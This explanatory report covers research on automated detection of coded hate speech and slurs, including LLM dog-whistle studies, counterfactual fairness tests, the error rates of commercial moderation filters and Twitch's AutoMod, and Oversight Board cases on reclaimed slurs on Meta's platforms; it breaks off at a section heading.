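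de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, worked with 19.4 million posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynistic one. They studied in-group language, which is broader than dog whistles and includes harmless words such as "looksmaxx", to improve one's appearance. Meta's Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms when the prompt supplied only the word and a definition of in-group language. With full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it got 90.3 per cent right. For Stormfront the figure with ten posts was 73.5 per cent, probably because its users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which the surrounding text doesn't explain.

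Examples can also mislead. "Apache" alludes to a transphobic joke about identifying as a helicopter, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about real helicopters.

The same models did worse at identifying which words belonged to a forum's private vocabulary. De Kock and colleagues scored them from 0 to 100 by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that belong to the vocabulary) with recall (the share of the vocabulary that the model flags). The best model reached 80.0 on Incels and 64.4 on Stormfront. Part of that gap comes from Incels users building words from the same few pieces, such as "-cel" and "-maxx". Without those words, the best Incels score fell to 71.0.

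Adding example posts generally made the models flag more words, including more of the wrong ones. This may be because the prompt labeled the posts as coming from an extremist forum. So context that helps a model explain a code word can also lead it to flag words that aren't code.

### Sorting the uses of one word

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) is the study closest to the question about "cosmopolitan". It started with 100 sentences, of which 50 contained a dog whistle, 25 used a glossary word innocently and 25 had no such word. The 62 crowdworkers judged correctly whether a dog whistle was present 66.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right 85.0 per cent of the time without examples, and Google's Gemini 86.7 per cent with a few. Accuracy in giving the dog whistle's meaning was lower, at 47.3 per cent for the crowdworkers, who chose from a list, and 73.5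 per cent for Gemini. By 2024, software was therefore better at this than ordinary readers, but that is a low standard because dog whistles are meant to go unnoticed by ordinary readers.

Next they made the task easier. They told GPT-4 which word to look at and what its coded meaning was, showed it ten sentences containing the word, and asked which ones used that meaning. They ran this three times and kept a sentence only if the answer was the same each time. On a small hand-labelled test, 95.7 per cent of the sentences that GPT-4 marked as coded were coded.

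The team then applied the method to 100,000 passages containing glossary terms, drawn from 45 controversial Reddit forums and from speeches in Congress. This produced 16,550 coded examples. When they checked 400 of these by hand, precision was 85.3 per cent, clearly lower than in the small test. It rises to 89.4 per cent if coded uses with a different meaning from the glossary's also count as correct, such as "terrorists" for liberals instead of Muslims. The method also misses an unknown number of coded uses, because it discards every sentence on which GPT-4's answers varied.

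Most of the remaining errors were sentences that referred to a coded meaning without endorsing it. Kruk and colleagues contrast two members of Congress. Cynthia McKinney said in 2001 that Muslims abroad feared a war against Islam, which they count as a reference. Robert Byrd said in 2003 that Americans would face a greater threat from "terrorists lying in wait", which they count as an intentional dog whistle about Muslims. That example is doubtful, because Byrd was speaking less than two years after the attacks of September 2001 and could have meant only terrorists. The 85.3 per cent figure therefore measures agreement with the researchers' judgement, and a different team might have arrived at a different number.

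### Rare uses and false alarms

About 17 per cent of the passages in that sample were labelled as coded. The share is presumably far lower on a general platform, where people write "cosmopolitan" about cities, a magazine and a drink. This difference matters more than any of the accuracy figures above.

Let *p* be the share of posts containing the word that use it in the coded sense, *r* the share of coded uses that a detector flags, and *f* the share of ordinary uses that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then:

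precision = (*p* × *r*) / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of coded uses and only 5 per cent of ordinary ones. Both figures are invented. For 100,000 posts containing "cosmopolitan", the results are:

| Share of uses that are coded | Coded posts flagged | Ordinary posts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 17% | 15,300 | 4,150 | 79% |
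| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |

The detector is equally good in every row. It looks ready for use in a laboratory test where half the examples are coded. But if only one post in a hundred is coded, 85 per cent of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. For even half of its flags to be right at that rate, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary post in 110.

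Sasse and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to discover new dog whistles. They gave their software a fifth of the known expressions in a collection of posts and asked it to find the others. The Twitter collection had 7 million tweets, 6 million of which contained no known dog whistle. One version, which used a small Llama model, found 60 per cent of the missing expressions, but only 0.94 per cent of its suggestions were correct. A moderator would have to read about a hundred suggestions to find one dog whistle. A more cautious version was right 10 per cent of the time but found only 1.5 per cent of the expressions.

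On the Reddit collection, where every post was supposed to contain a coded use, the best precision among the versions that asked a language model directly was only 20 per cent. These scores somewhat understate the system's performance, because a real dog whistle counted as a mistake if it was missing from the glossary used as the answer key. The system also missed emoji, expressions with common innocent uses such as "Federal Reserve", and recent coinages such as "jogger", which racists began using for Black people after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery in 2020.

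Results for general hate speech suggest that newer models haven't removed the difficulty. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by wrongly flagging a great many others. Coded hate makes up only part of that 0.29 per cent and is harder to spot.

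Older scoring software was fairly good at ranking hateful posts above others. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent with the highest scores. These averages suggest that roughly one tweet in twenty in that top group would be hateful. That proportion is too low to justify automatic deletion, but a human reviewer can work through the group.

### Hostility without the group's name

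Software also misses much coded hostility. Mendelsohn and colleagues took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled in the group's name with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. Perspective, a toxicity scorer that Google is now retiring, gave the dog whistle versions much lower toxicity scores. Even the slurs scored lower on average than the ordinary names, perhaps because the software didn't recognise some of them as referring to a group.

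Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, tested more recent systems on a similar change. They used a language model to rewrite each of 4,745 hateful posts as a polite argument for the same conclusion, and then to replace the group's name with a coded reference. The table gives the percentage of posts that each of four of their twelve systems recognised as hateful.

| System | Original hateful post | Polite argument | Polite argument, group coded |
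|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 |
| LlamaGuard3-1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 |

The last column makes the software look worse than it is. Human annotators could identify the target group in only 75.6 per cent of a sample of the coded texts, so some of what the software missed was unclear to people too. The test contained no innocent posts, so a system that flagged everything would have scored 100. Qwen3Guard did far better once the group's name was gone, but without innocent posts for comparison, we can't tell whether it understood the code or only reacted to odd phrasing.

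Su and colleagues also gave three small models the unstated step in each argument. On texts that hid the hostility behind disclaimers and hints, one model's score rose from 23.0 to 92.4 per cent. Some improvement was inevitable, because the unstated step nearly states the hostile conclusion. Still, the result suggests that these models can recognise hostility once someone else has worked out what the text implies.

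Extra information in the prompt also helps larger models. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that GPT-4o failed to label antisemitic until the prompt defined the relevant kinds of harm. Such definitions helped more with antisemitic rhetoric than with assaults and other actions. For *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 hand-labelled posts from TikTok and Bluesky, covering coded language of all kinds, including words invented to pass filters. Giving the models a new description of how people disguise meanings raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points over the best existing description. The gain is modest, and spotting coded language in general is easier than deciding what a particular senator meant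 by a single word.

### Who marks the answers

Every score in these studies measures how closely software matches a person's labels. For open and coded hate combined, agreement among Tonneau and colleagues' annotators was 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. De Kock and colleagues used one expert per forum, except in a small trial. Experts are necessary because most people don't know the vocabulary, but with only one, nobody can tell the expert's mistakes from the software's.

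The people who label posts may also see more than the software does. In the Twitter data behind *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025), annotators could look at attached images, links and replies. For some posts that the models failed to flag, the model's explanation included a request for more context, and the researchers agreed that the text alone wasn't enough. Counting such a case as a failure of understanding is a mistake, though the platform has still missed the post.

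Deniability makes this worse, because a speaker who wants it will choose wording that supports an innocent reading. If a detector becomes good at catching "cosmopolitan", that speaker can switch to another word. Sasse and colleagues imagine a shift to "cosmos". The switch is easy for the speaker, but everyone who still uses the old word in its ordinary sense can still be flagged by mistake.

A platform could reasonably use software to pick out likely coded uses and pass them to a reviewer who can see the thread and the account's other posts. An account that writes about cosmopolitans and posts Nazi symbols is easy to judge. But even the reviewer couldn't tell which meaning Hawley intended in his sentence, and a platform that can't establish the intended meaning has a weak case for removing a post. A chatbot asked about the sentence can explain both readings and say that the words fit either.

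## "That's so gay" and "That's so straight": tests that swap one word

Software that misses coded hostility can also flag sentences that contain no hostility. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a toxicity classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. A toxic comment was one rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The classifier scored "Some people are gay" as 98 per cent likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" as 2 per cent likely, though neither sentence comes close to meeting that definition.

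This happened because "gay" appeared unusually often in the toxic training comments, so the classifier learned to raise its score for any comment containing the word. In a long comment, the other words can lower the score. In "Some people are gay," the other words have little effect, so the score depends almost entirely on "gay."

### Measuring the difference

Garg and colleagues looked for this problem by changing the group in a comment and comparing the scores. They had a list of 50 identity terms and swapped each one for others on the list. Their standard, counterfactual token fairness, requires that

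|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text *x* and every swapped version *x′*. Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's score, and ε is the largest difference that the tester will accept. A token is a word as the software handles it, and "counterfactual" refers to the score the comment would have got if it had named another group.

They also calculated the average difference for each text, which they call the gap:

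gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swapped versions x′

The same classifier scored "Some people are Jewish" at 0.28, "Some people are Muslim" at 0.46 and "Some people are Christian" at 0.04. If these were the only terms besides "gay" and "straight", the gap for "Some people are gay" would be (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. The gap for "Some people are Christian" would be 0.41, even though that sentence's score is about right. The gap measures only inconsistency, so a classifier that scored every text at 0.98 would have a gap of zero.

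A more common check compares error rates, for example how often a classifier wrongly flags comments that mention gay people versus comments that mention straight people. A classifier can pass that check and fail the swap test because people write different things about the two groups. It may correctly judge the usual remarks about each group but misjudge a remark usually made about one group when someone makes it about the other.

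Swapping single words is crude. It turns "go straight home" into "go gay home", and "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to church" when the natural counterpart is "Jews go to temple". Garg and colleagues measured the gap only on comments of up to ten tokens, where a swap is more likely to make sense.

The method works on chatbots as well as classifiers. Researchers can ask a chatbot for a joke about women and then one about men, or for a speech on each side of a political question, and compare the refusals.

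### Three ways to close the gap

The simplest remedy is to replace every identity term on a list with the same placeholder before the software scores a comment. The placeholder shows that the comment names a group, but not which one. Two comments that differ only in those terms become identical, so the gap between their scores is zero.

Another remedy is to add copies of the training examples with the identity term swapped, and give each copy the original's label. If people labelled "My neighbours are gay" acceptable, the classifier also trains on "My neighbours are straight", labelled acceptable. Toxic comments are copied the same way, so "straight" also appears in some of the abuse that contained "gay". The aim is that no term should predict the label better than any other.

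Logit pairing changes what the classifier tries to achieve in training. A classifier of this kind first computes a number that can be as large or small as it likes, called the logit, and then squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x)))

where *g*(*x*) is the logit. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier to reduce its loss, a penalty for disagreeing with the labels. Garg and colleagues added a second penalty for giving different logits to a comment and a swapped version of it, chosen at random:

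total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

*J* is the ordinary loss, *y* is the label, and λ sets how much the second penalty counts. A score of 0.98 corresponds to a logit of about 3.9 and a score of 0.02 to about −3.9, so the logits of the gay and straight sentences are 7.8 apart. With λ = 1, that pair adds 7.8 to the total loss, about twice the ordinary loss of 3.9 for scoring an acceptable sentence at 0.98. With λ = 0.05, the pair adds only 0.39, so the penalty does little to change the classifier.

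The researchers trained with 35 of the terms and held out others to test whether the remedies would help groups missing from the training list. They measured the gaps on comments from a different forum. A smaller gap is better on the non-toxic comments.

| Remedy | Non-toxic comments, trained terms | Non-toxic comments, other terms | Toxic comments, trained terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
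| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Added examples | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |

Adding examples barely helped, and on a set of artificial non-toxic sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Blindness and logit pairing almost eliminated the gap for the terms used in training but did little for other terms, so somebody has to keep the list of terms up to date. None of the remedies noticeably changed how well the classifier ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones overall.

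The scores for individual sentences are more revealing than the averages. Each column below completes "Some people are" with a different word.

| Remedy | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Added examples | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

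Blindness treats the gay and straight sentences equally but gets both wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, a platform would now remove "Some people are straight" as well, because the placeholder takes on the bad associations of all the terms it replaces. This does not affect "Christian", which was one of the terms held out from replacement. Logit pairing gives all five sentences a low score, which is correct here.

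### When the scores should differ

Garg and colleagues then give a pair that shouldn't get equal scores. People on internet forums often use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight". They call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A classifier that has to score both sentences alike will either let the insult through or flag a remark that hardly anyone minds. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores in these cases can hurt the more vulnerable group.

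They give no figures for how people use the sentence, and say only that it is "arguably more likely" to count as toxic. Still, its history is a better reason for unequal treatment than the history of "It's okay to be white." A teenager who calls his homework gay may have nothing against gay people, but he is using the name of a group to mean "bad," and anyone who knows the idiom understands that without having heard of a campaign. The exceptions mostly depend on who is speaking. A gay man may say "That's so gay" fondly about his own record collection, much as people reclaim a slur.

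The classifier was wrong about "Some people are gay" and right about "That's so gay" for the same reason. Its training data included a great deal of abuse containing the word "gay". Only certain ways of using the word have that hostile history, but the classifier applied it to the word wherever it appeared. "Some people are gay" has no such history as a sentence, so someone who favours asymmetric treatment of minimal pairs has no more reason to defend its 98 per cent score than someone who opposes it.

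A swap test can't separate the two cases, because the classifier scores the gay version higher in both. Somebody has to decide beforehand which pairs should get equal scores.

Garg and colleagues tried to decide this with a simple rule that required equal scores mainly for texts people had labelled non-toxic. They reasoned that most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless, so equal scores will usually be right. If a comment is toxic only because of the group it names, however, most swaps will make it harmless, and equal scores would usually be wrong. A swap is also more likely to involve a stereotype when the original comment attacked the stereotyped group.

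This rule works for "Some people are straight" but fails on the pair that motivated it. "That's so straight" is presumably non-toxic, so the rule requires it to score the same as its swapped versions, including "That's so gay". The rule exempts the pair only when the tester starts from the insult. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with "black power", since an acceptable comment containing it may become toxic when the phrase is changed to "white power".

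The rule also affected texts it wasn't meant for. When the researchers applied logit pairing only to non-toxic comments, the gap on toxic comments fell too, from 0.241 to 0.029. The classifier had also stopped distinguishing between groups in the comments where the difference might matter. This happened because a classifier stores each word as a list of numbers, and the penalty had pushed the lists for different identity terms close together. That makes it hard for the classifier to tell "gay" from "straight" in an insult.

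Logit pairing does make the classifier miss some toxic comments, though this is a smaller problem than the example suggests. With λ = 5, it missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary classifier had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 were asymmetric, as "That's so gay" is, so the other 56 must have been missed for other reasons. Logit pairing also roughly halved the average difference between groups in how often the classifier wrongly flagged acceptable comments, from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but the difference in how often it caught toxic comments rose from 8.2 to 11.2 points. Someone mainly worried about the wrongful removal of comments about gay people would probably accept that tradeoff, but someone more worried about abuse might not.

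Asking people about each pair avoids the need for a rule. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, gave a language model real comments with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". One comment mentioned Muslim women and called headscarves a cultural choice. The model changed the women to Jewish men and the headscarves to yarmulkes, which swapping group names from a list wouldn't have done. Human raters then judged whether the two versions deserved the same label. A pair counted as good only if most raters said yes, and "unsure" counted as no.

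Raters would presumably reject the pair "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because the two sentences deserve different labels. Removing such pairs improves the test, because a classifier that gives different scores to the two sentences in an approved pair has almost certainly made a mistake. But it also removes the pairs that people argue about. If half the raters think that "It's okay to be white" deserves the same label as "It's okay to be black" and half don't, the pair is dropped, and the classifier's treatment of it doesn't affect the score. A good score therefore doesn't support either side of the argument about slogans.

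### Five commercial filters

The problem with "Some people are gay" was well known by 2018, so companies have had time to fix it in their commercial products. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services that websites use to screen posts, between March and August 2024. The table gives error rates on two of their four collections. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments with mostly open hostility, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and implied insults.

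| Service | Civil Comments: acceptable texts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful texts missed | SBIC: acceptable texts flagged | SBIC: hateful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
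| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective, also published that collection. All five services missed far more of the implied hostility. Some errors come from the choice of threshold, since several services were better at ranking hateful texts above acceptable ones than their yes-or-no decisions suggest.

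Even the results in the best row would look much worse on a real platform, because about half the texts in these collections were hateful, whereas Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29 per cent of tweets were. At that rate, if Amazon's filter made errors as often as it did on Civil Comments, it would catch about 270 hateful tweets in every 100,000 tweets and wrongly flag about 7,500 others.

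Hartmann and colleagues also ran a swap test, with 34 pairs of words for marginalised and dominant groups. They put the words into about 26,000 pairs of artificial sentences and about 9,000 pairs based on real posts. Unlike Garg and colleagues, they kept the sign of each score difference. The sign shows which group gets the higher score, but keeping it lets errors in opposite directions cancel out.

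The word "gay" made the largest difference. Sentences with it scored on average 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the same sentences with the dominant group's word. For "LGBTQ+" the difference was only 0.05, which suggests that the services reacted more to the particular word than to the topic. Amazon's service, the most accurate in the table, had the largest differences for words for Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's had the smallest differences overall.

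Words for Latinos mostly scored slightly lower than words for white people. A lower score makes a filter less likely to flag harmless mentions of the group, but also more likely to miss abuse of it. Hartmann and colleagues think the services' training data contained too few examples of such abuse.

The companies don't publish most of that data, so outsiders can't trace a score to its cause. But in the collection of real posts the researchers used, 85 per cent of the sentences containing ordinary names for marginalised groups were labelled "hate". A classifier trained on such a collection could do quite well by flagging every sentence that named one of these groups.

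To find the causes of the services' errors, two of the researchers read roughly 2,000 of them and used a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a score. Neutral sentences in which only the group's name had raised the score made up 27 per cent of Microsoft's wrong flags, 20 per cent of Amazon's and 6 per cent of Perspective's. Factual statements about a group made up 35 per cent of Google's. On a set of 400 passages about Jews, half of them hateful, Google's service flagged 385, which is close to blocking the subject altogether.

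The hateful texts that got through often named no group or used an unfamiliar substitute for a group's name. Reliance on group names therefore led to both hateful texts being missed and harmless ones being flagged.

### Twitch

Twitch is a live-streaming site where viewers chat with the streamer and each other. Its filter, AutoMod, holds suspicious messages for a moderator to review, and each streamer can choose how strict it is. Digiday's *As platform moderation standards vary, creators eye Twitch as a safe haven* cites Twitch's estimate that more than 80 per cent of channels use AutoMod.

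In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up private channels and sent more than 107,000 comments through Twitch's AutoMod, mostly at its strictest setting. AutoMod caught 22 per cent of the hateful comments, but only 6 or 7 per cent of those in the two collections of implied hate. Language models given Twitch's guidelines as instructions did much better.

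To find out what AutoMod reacted to, the researchers picked 110 hateful messages that it had missed and that contained no slurs. In each, they replaced the ordinary name of the group with a slur for the same group, and AutoMod then blocked all 110. Unusually for a swap test, the target stays the same and only the politeness of its name changes. Adding a slur does make a message worse, but AutoMod should have blocked the originals too, since they attacked the same people.

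Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words in an empowering or affectionate use "when such intent is clear". Shukla and colleagues tested this with 20 sensitive expressions, none of them slurs. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write inoffensive sentences containing them, some educational and some supportive. AutoMod blocked 89.5 per cent of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 per cent at the strictest. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary chat, because the researchers chose expressions that were likely to cause trouble. Across the main collections, AutoMod wrongly blocked about 16 per cent of acceptable messages. But people who discuss prejudice or encourage others who face it need the expressions in the small test, so the filter hardly works for them.

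Another of their tests is less convincing. They sent 100 hateful messages, of which AutoMod blocked 35, and then sent them again with 100 harmless messages mixed in. AutoMod blocked the same 35. Shukla and colleagues conclude that AutoMod doesn't take the conversation into account, which may well be true. But the harmless messages came from the same general collection and weren't replies to the hateful ones, so a careful human moderator wouldn't have changed any decisions either.

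The researchers also tested whether small changes to the text would defeat the filter. Some kinds of change cut AutoMod's detection of 50 sensitive expressions from 100 per cent to 4 per cent, though it still caught most altered versions of a few notorious slurs. Someone who wants to abuse a streamer can therefore get past it with little effort. A viewer writing a supportive message has no reason to alter the spelling, so their message is more likely to be held for a moderator.

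### What has happened to these filters

Three of the six filters in these two studies have closed or will close soon. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of Perspective and offers no help with moving to another service. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027 and recommends a newer product, Azure AI Content Safety. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down its older text-moderation models, the kind that Hartmann and colleagues tested, on 27 October 2025.

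Their replacement is omni-moderation, which OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) announced on 26 September 2024, a few weeks after the tests ended. Omni-moderation isn't among the models OpenAI has since scheduled for closure.

The remaining three still appear to be running. Amazon and Google still publish instructions for programmers who use their services, in AWS's *DetectToxicContent* and Google Cloud's *Method*. Amazon stopped offering three other features of Comprehend to new customers in April 2026, but AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* doesn't list toxicity detection among them. Twitch still documents AutoMod and its five levels of strictness. Any of these companies may have changed the model behind its service since 2024, so the error rates above may no longer apply.

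OpenAI says in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its moderation models, like other language software, may have "counterfactual bias" because the training data is biased. Its partial remedy resembles the added examples of Garg and colleagues but differs in one important way. OpenAI's staff wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group, such as Latinos, or an object, such as "black blanket". The sentences about groups were labeled "hateful" and those about objects "safe".

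Garg and colleagues kept the label when they swapped one group for another, but OpenAI replaced the group with an object and changed the label, to teach its model that "black" sometimes only describes a blanket. Training an earlier version on 69,000 added examples of this sort raised its score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect. The method should help with words that name a group but also have an everyday meaning. It doesn't help with "black power" and "white power", because both name a group and only their histories differ.

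The same document gives accuracy figures for thirteen categories of harmful content but no results from a swap test, so a website that wants to know how omni-moderation scores "Some people are gay" will have to test that sentence on its own.

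## Slurs on Meta's platforms: reclaimed words and a word whose meaning changed

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, decides itself what to remove, whereas companies such as Amazon and OpenAI supply a score and leave that decision to their customers. Meta also has a written policy on when people may use a slur. Outsiders can see some of its decisions because users can appeal to the Oversight Board, which Meta created. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and respond to its recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt the recommendations.

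### The policy and the lists

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It defines a slur as a word that "inherently" makes people feel excluded and intimidated because of a characteristic such as race, caste or sexual orientation. According to the definition, this is often because the word is connected with past discrimination and violence, so a word without that history can still count as a slur.

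People may still repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use one "self-referentially or in an empowering way", but Meta may remove the post if their intention is unclear. These exceptions are hard to reconcile with the word "inherently". If a word creates an atmosphere of intimidation by itself, two friends presumably couldn't use it without intimidating someone. A separate set of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* rules bans slurs from ads "in any context".

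The same word can be an insult in one country and harmless in another, so Meta keeps a list of slurs for each market, meaning a region or community. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) recommended that Meta explain how it makes these lists, and Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) explains the process. Regional staff study how local people use a word, what they mean by it and how common it is on the platforms. They collect at least 50 posts that contain the word, and policy teams review the evidence. Once a year, staff check whether each word on the list is still offensive.

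Fifty posts is a small sample. If staff picked them at random and found that 40 were hostile, the true share of hostile uses could be from about 67 to 89 per cent. The sample also can't show how people will use the word a year later.

Meta leans towards removing a post that contains a listed word unless the context shows a permitted use. According to the Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, Meta doesn't ask frontline reviewers to infer what a speaker intended, because it thinks this would lead to bias and uneven enforcement. Reviewers may consider intent only when it is "clear on the face of the content". Speakers who use a listed word in a permitted way therefore have to make that clear in the post, which friends talking to each other rarely do.

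On 7 January 2025, Meta announced a change in how it enforces the policy. According to the Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur*, the company would treat hateful conduct as a less severe violation, use automatic detection less and rely more on user reports. It would still search for violations automatically in countries in crisis, and could still remove posts automatically elsewhere. The definition of a slur was already in Meta's December 2024 text, before this change.

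Meta has continued to remove posts that use reclaimed slurs, even though waiting for users to report a post before acting on it should help the people who write them. Friends who enjoy a joke have no reason to report it.

### Five posts

The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five posts made between April and November 2025. Meta removed all five for containing slurs and restored them after the Board asked about them.

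In a podcast clip from Greece, a transgender drag queen used a Greek slur for gay men to describe their own walk, clothes and behaviour. In a video from Berlin, a Turkish-speaking user described themselves with a Turkish slur for gay men and joked about shocking the city's Turks. Both speakers were clearly talking about themselves, so missing context can't explain the removals.

A singer's Ecuadorian fan affectionately called another user "my cholo" in a comment. People have used "cholo" to demean indigenous and mixed-race Ecuadorians from poorer backgrounds, but Meta later accepted that it is often a term of endearment in Ecuador. Market-specific lists are meant to account for such local meanings.

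The Indian post was a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, who fought British rule in the nineteenth century. "Chamar" has been used to insult Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system, but many Dalits now use it with pride. It was also part of the man's name, so people can't name him in full if a filter deletes the word.

These cases can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board chose them from posts whose authors had appealed. In 2024 the Board recommended that Meta publish its accuracy audit results in a form that allows comparison across languages. By June 2026 Meta had built a new system for measuring accuracy but hadn't shared any data from it. Those figures would be useful because four of the five posts were in languages other than English.

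### The N-word and "cracker"

The fifth post, from the United States, contains a near-minimal pair. The video begins with a clip from an earlier rap battle in which a Black rapper repeatedly uses the N-word. A white rapper then repeats the sequence with "cracker", a derogatory word for white people, in place of the N-word. The user who posted the video called it "a friendly, artistic exchange". Meta eventually agreed that both rappers had used the words self-referentially, citing first-person phrases such as "one of my crackers". Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes the white rapper's use as "comparable" to the Black rapper's.

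Meta removed both verses together and later restored them together. Neither Meta nor the Board says which word caused the removal. If it was only the N-word, the removal is not evidence of how Meta treats "cracker".

The reasons Meta gave for restoring the video are more informative, because they are the same for both words despite their different histories. The N-word is tied to American slavery and segregation, and "cracker" has no similar history. The Oversight Board describes reclamation as members of a "stigmatized group" using words that others have used against them, which fits the Black rapper but not really the white one. However, Meta's exception covers slurs that people use self-referentially *or* in an empowering way. Empowerment makes sense only for a group that others have held down, but anyone can refer to themselves.

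This allows a platform to treat the two verses alike without treating the words as equally bad. Everyone may use their own group's slur, so the same rule permits different words to different speakers. The white rapper's joke presumably depends on this rule. A white performer can't repeat the original verse and has to substitute the nearest available word.

A filter that reads only a transcript could easily misapply this rule. If the white rapper had repeated the verse unchanged, software that took first-person phrases as evidence of self-reference would have let it through, although anyone watching could see that the speaker was white. The person who uploads a video may also be neither of the performers, so even complete information about the account holder might not identify the speaker.

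The decision leaves open whether "cracker" is a slur under Meta's definition, which requires an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation. People disagree about whether the word can create one. If a Black rapper seriously insulted a white opponent with it, people who favour symmetric treatment would remove the insult, as they would remove the N-word from a white rapper. Those who favour asymmetric treatment could reply that "cracker" doesn't exclude or intimidate white people, and so should never have been on a list of slurs. The Board didn't have to settle the question, because the verse it reviewed was acceptable either way, and its summary decisions set no precedent.

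### Removing one image from a set

Some of Meta's mistakes have a simpler cause than difficulty knowing who is speaking. In September 2025 a Brazilian user posted nine images on Instagram about older lesbian couples whose relationships other people had described as close friendships. Two of the images contained "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians. The user explained that lesbians like herself were reclaiming the word.

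Meta removed one of the other images but later conceded that it contained no slur, according to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026). Even a simple list of banned words would not have flagged that image. The decision also says that the other images used the word in a positive way, so Meta had no good reason to remove those either.

The Oversight Board had seen a similar problem in Argentina. In January 2025, shortly before a protest against President Javier Milei, a user there posted a poem as a carousel of eight images. The second image told readers that they might not feel affected because they were not a woman, a pensioner, a student, a "puto" or a "trava". The last two words are slurs for gay men and trans women. Meta's software sent that image to a reviewer, who removed it without being able to see the other seven. A second reviewer upheld the removal on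 appeal. The Board called it "virtually impossible" for a reviewer to reach the right decision from the single image, and recommended that reviewers see the whole carousel.

The image had received about 6,000 views, and nobody had reported it. A system that waited for reports would have left it up.

Even a reviewer who had read the whole poem might have had trouble applying Meta's exceptions. The internal guidelines allow slurs in posts that condemn a slur or other hateful conduct, but the poem mostly condemned indifference to the government's policies. The Board decided that the poem touched on several exceptions without fitting neatly into any. It still ruled that Meta was wrong to remove the image, because the poet wasn't attacking the groups that the slurs refer to. Meta had already restored the image after the Board selected the case.

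### Why insiders can use the word

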